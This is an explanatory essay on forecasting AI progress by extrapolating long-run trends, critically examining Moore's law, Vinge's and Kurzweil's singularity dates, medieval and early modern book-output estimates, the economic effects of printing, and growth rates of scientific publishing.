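# Forecasting AI progress from the long-run history of information technology

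## How history is turned into a forecast of AI progress

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits a mathematical curve to many years of measurements of some quantity, then extends the curve past the last measurement. Demographers, economists and engineers use this method, and since the 1980s several writers have applied it to artificial intelligence. Because AI's own record is short, they have drawn on the longer histories of printing, scientific writing, industrialisation and computing. Their forecasts often end with a date by which machines will match or surpass human thinking.

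The argument behind such a date has five steps, though few authors write all of them out.

1. The forecaster assembles a historical series, such as the number of books printed per year or the price-performance of computers (the amount of computing that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys). The thing counted has to stay the same thing throughout. The forecaster also has to pick the data points by some rule other than how neatly they sit on a line.
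2. The forecaster fits a curve. Several formulas usually pass close to the same points, so either the data can rule out the rival formulas or the forecast has to include what the rivals predict.
3. The forecaster assumes that the curve continues. This holds if the causes of past growth persist, or if new causes take over in time. It fails at a structural break, a date at which the process behind a series changes, so that earlier data no longer describe it.
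4. The forecaster assumes that AI lies on the curve. AI then has to belong to the reference class, the set of past cases that a new case is assumed to resemble. AI programs run on computers, so the falling cost of computing bears on them directly. The link from the output of early printing presses is much looser.
5. The forecaster assumes that the measured quantity brings what people actually care about. That may be capability, meaning the tasks a system can complete and how reliably, or decision quality, meaning how well choices or predictions serve their purpose. Twice the computing need not complete twice the tasks, and a library with twice the books need not produce better decisions.

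The argument needs all five steps to hold. Someone who gives each step an independent 80% chance of holding should give all five together about 33%. If any step fails, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect the predicted date, but that doesn't show that AI will progress slowly.

### The shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by a constant percentage per year, so the time it takes to double, called its doubling time, stays the same. For example, money at 7% interest doubles about every ten years, whatever the balance. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks as time passes. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity can do that, so the formula must fail by that date. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Its usual formula is the logistic curve, in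 which the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity approaches the ceiling.

The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first grow by about 7% a year. The exponential is 2^(t/10), where t is the year, the hyperbolic curve is (100/(100 − t))^7, and the S-curve is a logistic with a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
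| 20 | 4 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 16 | 36 | 14 |
| 60 | 64 | 610 | 39 |
| 80 | 256 | 78,125 | 72 |
| 100 | 1,024 | infinite | 91 |

In year 20, the three curves have values between 3.9 and 4.8. Historical estimates can easily be off by more than this difference, so a forecaster in year 20 could defend any of the three curves. By year 60, the highest value is more than fifteen times the lowest. The hyperbolic curve takes 9.4 years to double at the start, 4.7 years from year 50, and less than a year from year 90.

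Authors usually plot such series on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the page multiplies the value by the same factor, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on this scale. Hyperbolic growth bends upward more and more steeply, and an S-curve starts straight and then flattens. The scale fits an enormous range on one page, but it also makes large errors look small. On a chart that spans fifteen powers of ten, a point that is wrong by a factor of two is only 2% of the chart's height from its correct position.

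### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made the forecast that later writers took as their template. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from cost. Putting more components on one chip spreads the expense over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip, so at any given time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through five data points from 1959 to 1964.

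Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold rise in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design that wasted less of the surface. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer, but the newest memory chips already wasted almost no space, so he thought cleverer design could add at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

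This procedure is better than extending a line because engineers can check each cause separately, but it can still go wrong. Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, found that the memory chips Moore had in mind failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. The slowdown came almost at once instead of over five years, so Moore predicted the new slope correctly but overestimated the number of components.

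Mollick's larger finding is that "Moore's law" is several laws that replaced one another. The doubling time went from 12 months to 24, though popular versions use 18, and the quantity measured changed from components at the lowest cost to the density of the leading memory chips. These revisions kept the law looking accurate. The industry also planned its production around the law, which helped make it come true. Anyone who treats Moore's law as a single natural regularity, unbroken since 1965, is assuming a continuity that the law's users partly created.

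### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, used the trend behind Moore's chip forecasts to predict the development of minds. In a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", and the world would pass beyond human understanding.

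A decade later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought hardware as powerful as a brain would probably have to come first, with the software following after many false starts. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than usually estimated, in which case the machines of the day could be ten orders of magnitude short. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, or 33 years at one doubling a year and 66 at one every two years, so uncertainty about the brain's computing power could shift the date by about as many years as the forecast covered.

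Vinge also gave a reason to expect the trend to continue. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Unlike most forecasts of this kind, his described what would happen if it were wrong. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines.

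Vinge used the curve only to date the arrival of a machine smarter than people. Such machines would then build still better ones on a shorter time scale, and forecasters would have to discard their old models. In 2001 he contrasted this view with the mathematician John von Neumann's remark, decades earlier, about an approaching "essential singularity". Von Neumann was thinking of technological progress in general, while Vinge's idea depended on the creation of something smarter than humans.

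### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on reading machines and speech recognition, extended the argument from chips to all technology and back to the origin of life. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that any evolutionary process speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for building the next. The historian Henry Adams's "law of acceleration" of 1904 was a forerunner of this idea.

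Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of how much computing speed $1,000 bought, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Moore's law covers only the last part of the chart, the era of integrated circuits. Price-performance also rose through the earlier eras of electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so the line bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It is superexponential but not hyperbolic, and he states that growth rates stay finite. He uses "Singularity" to mean a period of change so fast that unaided people could not follow it.

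The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, questioned whether such trends predict anything or merely connect milestones that somebody chose. Kurzweil replied, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, that the trends became clearer as he added more machines, and that no device of 1901 could compete with one of 2001. His reply establishes the direction of the trend, which hardly anyone disputes. But the forecast dates depend on the trend's exact shape, and the researcher Ilkka Tuomi has challenged the underlying computing data.

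Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, and a new technology takes over as the old one nears its ceiling. Suppose that every technology improves price-performance a thousandfold in twenty years and then stalls, and that its successor starts from where it stopped. The joined S-curves then track an exponential with a doubling time of two years. If each technology makes its thousandfold gain faster than the last, the joined curve is superexponential. Both results require successors that arrive on time and have higher ceilings. Kurzweil counted at least four such transitions in the history of computing, which is a small number of cases to support a law. He expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The physicist Theodore Modis objects that the joined curve may itself be part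 of one larger S-curve.

The essay also offers a small mathematical model. Price-performance, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = kW,

which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = kNW, and the solution is a double exponential. (The solution he prints has t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly; the formula he fits to the machines is a true double exponential.)

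The model's weak point is its unexplained assumption that existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge in strict proportion to its amount. If W is replaced by W^a in the simpler equation, growth is exponential when a = 1, as the model assumes, hyperbolic when a is above 1, and slower than exponential when a is below 1, which would describe research that gets harder as it advances.

### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

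Kurzweil derives his forecast dates from the growth in computing power per dollar. A profile in the NZ Herald describes a chart of this growth over 85 years. He said the rising line showed why the Singularity was only 20 years away.

To turn a hardware curve into a date for machine intelligence, he needs an estimate of the brain's computing power. In the 2001 essay, he multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His fitted formula predicts that $1,000 will buy this much computing power around 2023, and that of ten billion brains, his figure for the human race, around 2049. He adds that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move the dates by relatively few years.

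That is true only while doublings stay fast. By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 of computing in 2000 performed roughly 10^9.4 calculations per second, about 23 doublings short of one brain. The gap closes in 2023 if computing doubles every year, and around 2046 at Moore's two-year rate. From 2000 onward, the projection also switches to the simpler calculations that neural networks use, which Kurzweil takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimates that this switch is equivalent to about six years of progress.

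Hardware alone gives no date for human-level AI, because brain-scale computing is, as Kurzweil himself says, necessary but not sufficient. He expects the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its design, with scanners that also improve exponentially. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expects both the hardware and the software to be ready by the end of the 2020s. He therefore gives 2029 as the date when a machine will pass a valid Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human by conversation. He repeated that date in remarks reported by Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*. The 49 machines on his chart support the hardware part of this estimate but are not evidence of how long the software will take.

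Kurzweil derives the later date from how much computation money will buy. He projects in the book that in the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, about as much as all human brains together. He puts a year's spending at a trillion dollars, which would buy a billion times that. He therefore sets the Singularity at 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created in one year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

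*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, finds no good reason for setting the threshold at a billion. It grants that the number might serve as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened, but points out that the events Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s would already be disruptive. Kurzweil has also kept the 2045 date while changing the threshold. In 2017 he spoke of enhancing human intelligence a billionfold, but the publisher's description of his 2024 book says "a millionfold". On his 2001 curve, a thousandfold increase takes about seven years at that point, so a date taken strictly from the curve should have changed. The 2045 date is better understood as a hardware projection combined with a personal judgement about how much hardware amounts to a rupture in history.

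### Transformationalists and skeptics

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the people who argue over such forecasts into "transformationalists", who think continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider it likely. Weak skeptics, of whom Modis is the main example, accept long-range forecasting but reject the predicted rate of change or the model used. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that such forecasts cannot be made meaningfully or do not deserve priority.

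Fisher and Severini say the camps disagree about three questions: whether intelligence can exist and be recognised outside biology, how long a period a forecast may cover, and whether technology will grow exponentially, hold steady or stagnate. They argue that none of the answers can be scientifically proved, so the debate depends more on beliefs about history and technological change than on the technology itself. They also raise a problem with expert surveys, which Bostrom used in place of Kurzweil's curves. About 68% of the respondents in his surveys came from conferences that the pollsters had run, in a community where singularity thinking was common. Fisher and Severini show that these experts could plausibly have taken their dates from the curves, but not that they did. If they did, a forecaster who cites both the surveys and the curves is counting the same evidence twice.

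Their main claim fits the assumption that a curve will continue for decades. Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, and Kurzweil says the two disagree only about when the S-curves will level off, a question that measurements of today's chips cannot settle.

The claim fits other parts of the argument less well. Fisher and Severini describe the quarrel between Kurzweil and Modis as one over model specification rather than "historical priors", and later data can narrow a quarrel over models. In their example, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72%, but use in the United States is now about 92%. They also cite Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, economists who estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Kurzweil's model depends on whether research gets harder as it advances, and this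 estimate is evidence on that question. Whether more computing produces more capability is a technical question, which researchers can study by building and testing systems with different amounts of computing. A reader could accept all 49 of Kurzweil's machines and the curve through them, and still reject his 2029 forecast because of a technical view about software.

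## Printing: what was counted and what it caused

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Forecasters who want a long history of information technology often start with him because estimates of European book output reach back almost a thousand years before his press. In *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, the economic historians Buringh and Van Zanden (2009) estimated how many manuscripts and printed books Western Europe produced in each century from the sixth to the eighteenth. They called books the "hardware" that stored ideas and proposed using book output as a stand-in for the output of ideas.

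### Counting books that no longer exist

Nobody recorded how many manuscripts medieval scribes copied, so researchers estimate the number from the copies that survive. Just over a million manuscripts remain in libraries and private collections, according to Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023). Buringh and van Zanden took a sample, corrected it for under-represented regions and periods, and scaled it up to account for lost copies. Old library catalogues give some idea of the losses. Reason's *How Printing Presses Ignited the First Information Revolution* (2025) reports that the Sorbonne in Paris listed 2,066 volumes, 300 of them already missing. Buringh used records from hundreds of medieval libraries, many of them British, to estimate an average loss of 25 to 40% per century.

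The loss rate chosen within that range affects the slope of the series as well as its level. If a quarter of the remaining manuscripts disappear each century, each survivor from eleven centuries ago stands for about 24 originals, and each survivor from five centuries ago for about 4. At 40% per century, the figures are about 276 and 13. The higher rate therefore raises a ninth-century estimate twelvefold but a fifteenth-century estimate only threefold, so a 25-fold rise calculated at the lower rate would shrink to about 6.5-fold. Using a single rate for all centuries is a simplification, but it shows how heavily the slope depends on the evidence for losses. Buringh acknowledged large uncertainties and argued that the noise was still much smaller than the growth over the whole Middle Ages. That is a reasonable defence of the thousand-year trend, but it gives less support to the change from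 any one century to the next.

For printed books, the two historians counted editions in library catalogues and multiplied the count by an estimated print run. According to their appendix, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, they assumed that the average run rose from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500, and then slowly to 1,000 by 1800. They considered these numbers conservative, since some Bibles and schoolbooks had runs of more than a hundred thousand. They corrected for lost manuscripts but not for printed books lost without trace, so their series probably understates the jump in book production when printing arrived.

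The totals below come from *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* (Tentotwo, 2011), a chart for which a Wikimedia contributor copied the historians' figures. The totals for printed books exclude pamphlets (fewer than 50 pages), Russia and Ottoman Europe. The last column divides each century's total by the previous century's.

| Century | Manuscripts (thousands) | Printed books (thousands) | Growth factor |
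|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 14 | – | – |
| 7th | 11 | – | 0.8 |
| 8th | 44 | – | 4.1 |
| 9th | 202 | – | 4.6 |
| 10th | 136 | – | 0.7 |
| 11th | 212 | – | 1.6 |
| 12th | 769 | – | 3.6 |
| 13th | 1,762 | – | 2.3 |
| 14th | 2,747 | – | 1.6 |
| 15th | 4,999 | 12,589 | 6.4 |
| 16th | – | 217,444 | 12.4 |
| 17th | – | 531,941 | 2.4 |
| 18th | – | 983,874 | 1.8 |

### Growth before Gutenberg

Scribes increased their output about 370-fold between the sixth and fifteenth centuries. In the fifteenth century they copied almost 5 million manuscripts, nearly as many as in the previous nine centuries together. Monasteries seem to have mattered most in the early period, and universities and lay readers later. The number of universities, the number of monasteries and the share of people living in towns together account for almost 60% of the variation in medieval output per head. Output also grew because paper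 replaced parchment and scribes found faster ways to copy, but most of the growth reflects the rising number of institutions that wanted books.

The growth was also very uneven. Output fell by a third between the ninth and tenth centuries and had only just recovered by the eleventh. A forecaster can therefore get almost any doubling time from this series by choosing where to start and stop:

| Period | Total growth | Doubling time |
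|---|---|---|
| 7th to 9th century | 19-fold | 47 years |
| 9th to 11th century | 5% | about 2,800 years |
| 11th to 13th century | 8-fold | 65 years |
| 14th to 16th century | 79-fold | 32 years |
| 16th to 18th century | 4.5-fold | 92 years |
| 6th to 18th century | 73,000-fold | 74 years |

The last row corresponds to the average growth of around 1% a year that Buringh and van Zanden give for the whole period. Few centuries came close to this average. Printed output grew more slowly after 1600 than manuscript output had in the twelfth century.

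### Copies, editions and prices

The series starts from individual handwritten copies for manuscripts and from editions for printed books. Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* explains that a new edition of Gutenberg's Bible counts again, but an unchanged reprint does not. Converting editions into copies depends entirely on assumed print runs.

*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) takes its count of 27,873 editions from the British Library's catalogue of fifteenth-century printing. Scribes made about 5 million manuscripts in the same century, so a chart that joined the two counts without converting editions to copies would show book production collapsing just as printing arrived. The 12.6 million printed copies work out to roughly 450 per edition. This is near the top of the assumed range of 100 to 500, which makes sense if most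 of the printing happened late in the century.

Counts of copies are better for studying how widely texts spread, while counts of editions are closer to the number of different works in circulation. Five hundred copies of a prayer book reach many more readers than one copy, but they add only one text. A forecaster who uses copies to measure new ideas will therefore exaggerate their growth after 1450.

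Estimates of how much printing reduced costs vary even more. In 1483, the Ripoli Press in Florence produced 1,025 copies of Plato's *Dialogues* for three florins, while a scribe would have produced one copy for one florin. That makes printing 341 times cheaper per copy. Our World in Data also cites a broader estimate by the economic historian Gregory Clark, who compared craftsmen's wages with the price of a standard book and found a 20-fold rise in productivity over the first two centuries of printing. The price buyers paid fell less. Dittmar gives a fall of two-thirds in real terms between 1450 and 1500, equivalent to halving about every 32 years. Dutch prices then took three centuries to halve. Printers used much the same technology in 1800 as in 1500, so there was little to drive another fall as large as the first.

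### A literacy series made out of books

Buringh and van Zanden also estimated literacy, but they calculated it from their book figures, so a correlation between the two is not evidence that books taught Europe to read. According to Baselight's *Charting The "Rise Of The West"*, a description of the dataset, they started with book consumption per head, allowed for the effect of falling prices, and converted the result into literacy rates.

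The allowance for prices depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is how strongly purchases respond to price. The historians took a value of 1.4 from modern economic research. In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose prices fall to a third and consumption per head rises 14-fold. With an elasticity of 1.4, cheaper books explain a factor of 3^1.4, or about 4.7, which leaves a threefold increase to be explained by literacy. The remaining increase would be 4.7-fold with an elasticity of 1, and only 1.6-fold with an elasticity of 2. The calculation would also attribute the effects of rising incomes or religious enthusiasm to literacy unless the historians removed them separately.

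The method may give sensible estimates where nothing better exists. But it can't test whether books raised literacy, because its literacy estimate automatically rises when book consumption rises at constant prices.

A real test requires a separate measure of literacy, and historians usually use whether people could sign their names. Ogilvie, Edwards and Küpker (2022), in *Economically relevant human capital or multi-purpose consumption good?*, had data on both book ownership and signatures for more than 5,000 people in a small town and a village in Württemberg, in southern Germany, between 1610 and 1900. The state required officials there to list people's possessions at marriage and at death, down to objects of no value. Book ownership was very high from an early date, although the local economy stagnated until well into the nineteenth century. The books were overwhelmingly religious, and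 ownership varied by sex, wealth and place of residence in ways that did not fit the idea that books indicated economically useful skills.

Two slow-growing settlements cannot represent Amsterdam or London. Ogilvie and colleagues also accept that specialised books may be a good measure of skill among a small elite. Their other objection applies to all the book production figures. Dutch publishers produced half of Europe's books around 1700 and sold many of them abroad, so the figures show where printers worked but can be a poor guide to where people read.

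### Was the press a discontinuity?

AI Impacts used the Utrecht series to test whether the press caused a sudden jump. The group measures the size of a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same progress. It found jumps of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550. It also found jumps of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, long before anyone in Europe printed with movable type.

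This test is weak because the early data have only one point per century. AI Impacts warns that people living through a hundred-year jump between points a hundred years apart might not have noticed it. It would have preferred a measure that tracked the technology directly, such as pages produced per worker per hour, but found no suitable data. Its English price series has only 32 quotations from before 1450. The press brought a sharp break in prices if the trend starts after paper reached England, but printing may only have continued a decline that paper had begun if the trend starts earlier.

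AI Impacts also fitted one exponential before 1500 and another after it, and found that the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. This looks like a structural break, plausibly caused by a commercial market taking over from monasteries and universities. But the 43-year figure averages a sharp rise with a period of slower growth. Going by the century totals, output doubled only every 92 years between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, not far from the medieval pace. The press raised the level of output enormously, but the evidence that it permanently raised the growth rate is much weaker.

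### What printing did to cities

The economist Jeremiah Dittmar looked for the effects of printing by comparing the later growth of 205 European cities that had a press by 1500 with that of cities without one. Few cities have usable income records, so he used population as a sign of prosperity. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so a city grew only if it could attract migrants.

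Between 1500 and 1600, printing cities grew 20 percentage points more than the others. A regression that controlled for population, universities, ports, rivers, political institutions and other influences found about the same difference. Between 1400 and 1500, when most of these cities had no press or had only just acquired one, they did not grow significantly more than the others.

Printers could still have chosen cities that were about to prosper, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects who adopts a technology but has no other connection to the outcome. Durable type required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, and the recipe was a trade secret. Most early printers were Germans who had learned the craft from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, and nobody is known to have published instructions for casting type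 before 1540. Cities near Mainz therefore tended to get presses sooner. Dittmar used distance to predict which cities would adopt printing, then tested whether cities with a higher predicted chance of adoption grew faster. He estimated a growth advantage of 78 percentage points over the century. He reports 60% faster growth in his abstract and a range of 20 to 78 percentage points in his conclusion.

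The upper estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is half as large as the estimate itself, so a 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of about 1% to one of more than 200%. It also assumes that being near Mainz, in a busy part of Europe, did not help cities in other ways. Dittmar found no significant link between distance and growth in 1400–1500. However, his best estimate of the link in that century was slightly stronger than in the next one, only much noisier, so cities near Mainz may already have been growing faster. (In an earlier version of the paper, which allowed for differences between countries, the link for 1400–1500 pointed the other way, again without being significant.)

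He repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none of these gave a significant effect. The estimates range from strongly negative to strongly positive, probably because distance from those cities predicts adoption poorly. The simple regression is less ambitious but more reliable, and it is reasonable to think that printing had a real effect of around 20 percentage points.

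Most of that effect came from ports. Inland cities with a press had only a small, statistically insignificant advantage. Taken literally, the estimate for ports implies that a press made a port about four times as large by 1600 as it would otherwise have been. The estimate rests on only 16 ports with presses, so its exact size is unreliable, but Dittmar explains the pattern convincingly. Printers published hundreds of commercial arithmetics and merchants' manuals between 1480 and 1550. Readers learned from them to convert currencies, calculate interest, divide profits and keep accounts, skills that paid best where there was long-distance trade. Books were also heavy and expensive to move, which kept many of the benefits local. Sending them about 360 km between Lyon and Poitiers in the late 1500s added 20% to the price.

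Economists have found no evidence that printing raised productivity or income per head in whole economies. Dittmar compares this with computers, which had no detectable effect on productivity until the mid-1990s. The book trade may have been too small to noticeably affect national totals. Printing cities may also have gained migrants at the expense of other places. Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for 18 to 68% of urban growth in the sixteenth century, but this estimate assumes that presses did not slow growth elsewhere.

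The growth advantage of printing cities also did not last everywhere. In the raw comparison, it shrinks to 7 percentage points when the period extends to 1800. Dutch printing cities grew more slowly than their neighbours in the sixteenth century, and German ones suffered badly in the Thirty Years War. The wars in both regions were partly religious, and print had helped to spread the religious dispute.

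### Competition and content

Later work suggests that the number of presses mattered less than what they printed and how hard printers competed. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) assembled data on printing in European cities from 1454 to 1600 and found that cities grew more where printers published more business education books. In the 2011 study, by contrast, the number of editions per head was not associated with growth among the cities with the most complete records. A forecaster who counts all books together would miss this difference.

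Printing was one of the first industries run mainly by profit-seeking firms. These firms had large fixed costs and competed in highly concentrated local markets, as Dittmar and Seabold explain on the LSE blog. According to Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019), they say that prices plunged as printers competed. Competition from printers who copied Gutenberg's machine therefore caused part of the fall in price that a forecaster might credit to the machine itself.

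The effects of competition are hard to separate from those of demand, because a prosperous city attracts more printers. Dittmar (2015), in *New media, competition and growth*, therefore used the early deaths of owner-managers, which changed the competition in a city for reasons that had little to do with its prospects. He collected yearly records for more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities and found that firms whose managers died lost a great deal of output.

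### Did print itself change anything?

Historians have argued over what printing caused. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein claimed that print transformed intellectual life by making texts uniform and durable. A scribe who copied a faulty manuscript usually added new errors, while a printer could correct the next edition. Scholars in distant cities could discuss the same page or diagram, and they could compare many books side by side and combine ideas from them. She thought printers' workshops also mattered because they brought scholars together with merchants and craftsmen.

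Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that printing did not by itself make texts reliable. Early readers often had good reason to distrust printed books, because pirated and careless editions were common. The astronomer Tycho Brahe, one of Eisenstein's examples of a scholar who benefited from print, set up his own press and paper mill on his island, partly to keep control of his work. In Johns's account, people made print trustworthy over several generations, through guild rules, licensing, learned societies and the reputations of booksellers. Eisenstein defended her view in a 2002 exchange with Johns. She was comparing print with hand copying, and even a sloppy edition spread more nearly identical copies than scribes could.

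Eisenstein and Johns could both accept every number in the Utrecht series, but they disagree about whether a machine's properties are enough to predict its effects. If Eisenstein is right, a forecaster can reason from what the press does, whereas Johns's view implies that the same press will have different effects under different institutions, and that these may take a century to appear. The evidence of an effect in Dittmar's study supports Eisenstein, but the large gap between ports and inland cities is closer to what Johns would expect.

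AI companies and their supporters now repeat the popular claim that print "democratized knowledge", and say that AI will do something similar. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, the art historian Sonja Drimmer (2025) argues against each part of that claim. She points out that people had reproduced images and text by pressing them onto surfaces since ancient Mesopotamia, and that Gutenberg's press also needed paper, roads, ships and customers who could already read. She argues that making a commodity cheaper, as the press did, is not democratisation, which means giving more people political power. She adds that a lot of what printers produced was nonsense, so spreading printed words was not the same as spreading knowledge.

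Her point about customers fits the manuscript figures well, because demand for books had been growing for centuries before printing began in Mainz, and her point about knowledge fits the Württemberg inventories. But she is criticizing a slogan, and she offers no evidence against the narrower claim that printing helped some cities grow. Anyone arguing from printing to AI has to use that narrower claim and explain why AI today is more like the merchants' manuals in busy ports than the prayer books in Württemberg.

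### Forecasting books from 1400 and from 1600

The history of printing gives forecasters no stable rate to use, even if one accepts that printing caused growth in some cities. Someone in 1400 who knew the totals up to the fourteenth century would have seen book output grow by an average factor of 1.94 per century, and so would have forecast 5.3 million books for the fifteenth. Scribes copied close to that number, 5.0 million, but printers added another 12.6 million. For the sixteenth century, the same rule gives 10 million, about one twenty-first of the actual figure.

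A forecaster in 1600 who had learned from this mistake might have discarded the medieval data and used the most recent growth factor, 12.4 per century. That forecast would have been five times too high for the seventeenth century and 34 times too high for the eighteenth, because printers had already replaced scribes and that gain could not be repeated.

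## Scientific and technical writing: growth in volume and in useful knowledge

European book totals include both prayer books and merchants' manuals, so they are a poor guide to how fast useful knowledge grew. Counts of scientific papers look more promising, because papers are supposed to report something new and the record goes back to the first scientific journals in 1665.

### Price's law of growth

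Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, used counts of papers to develop a theory of how science grows. His *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951) tracked the total number of summaries printed in the journal *Physics Abstracts* since 1900 and the total number of papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra, since 1760. Both totals doubled every ten to twelve years while they were growing exponentially.

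Around 1880, the yearly number of publications in the algebra series stopped rising and held steady. Price suggested that the research front had moved elsewhere and the subject no longer attracted extra workers, though he allowed that gaps in the bibliography might explain the change. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a single field will keep growing as fast as science in general.

In a later paper, *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) estimated that the literature and manpower of science doubled every 10 to 15 years. He thought this had held for nearly 300 years and had multiplied science by a little less than a million. Over 300 years, doubling every 15 years gives a millionfold increase, while doubling every 10 years gives a billionfold one, so his total fits only a doubling time near 15 years.

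Price also proposed a mechanism for this growth. The average paper receives about one citation a year, and a new paper cites about 12 older ones, so every 12 existing papers give rise to one new paper a year, or growth of about 8%. But this is nearly an accounting identity, because if each new paper cites about 12 others and the literature grows by 8% a year for any reason, the average paper will receive about one citation a year.

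Price never expected science to keep growing exponentially. According to a review of his 1963 book in The New York Review of Books, the United States would have two scientists for every inhabitant within a century at the growth rate of the early 1960s. In their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield stress that he cared more about the S-curve than about the exponential. By 1965 he believed that the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling below the old trend since about 1950. He calculated that growth on an S-curve takes about three doubling times to go from unrestricted to saturated, whatever the ceiling. He therefore expected a "virtual breakdown" of growth in those countries between about 1980 and 1995, while developing countries kept the world total doubling as before.

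### Later estimates

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combined four large publication databases and used a statistical procedure to identify the dates at which growth changed.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |
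| Whole period | 4.10% | 17.3 years |

Price's doubling time of 10 to 15 years fits the industrial revolution and the decades in which he was writing, but not the other two periods. He was right that world growth would continue, but publications by British scientists show no sign of the saturation he predicted for leading countries. They grew by 6.8% a year until 1959, by 8.65% a year from then until 1983, and by 6.42% a year after that.

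A single exponential fitted the combined data better than a single logistic curve, which seems to count against Price's S-curve. For the physical and technical sciences alone, the logistic curve fitted slightly better. Curves with several breaks fitted much better than either, so neither simple formula describes the history well.

Bornmann and colleagues link the breaks in the growth rate to industrialisation, depressions and the world wars, but they did not test these explanations. They also report a burst of growth in the technical sciences, at 22.78% a year between 1793 and 1810, and leave its cause to future research. Without known causes, nobody can say when the next break will come. A forecaster in 1881 who extended the previous 66 years of growth to 1952 would have predicted about 3.5 times the actual number of publications.

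Even the estimate of recent growth depends on the method. An earlier study with the same main title, *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), used the 756 million references in papers from 1980 to 2012 to estimate how much scientists had published in each year since 1650. By this measure, output grew by 0.45% a year until about 1753, 2.35% until about 1926, and 8.13% after that. Counting the papers themselves, which was possible only from 1980, gave 2.96% a year. References exaggerate growth because scientists prefer to cite recent work. Over 50 years, annual growth of 8.13% multiplies the literature by 50, 5.08% by 12, and 2.96% by 4.3.

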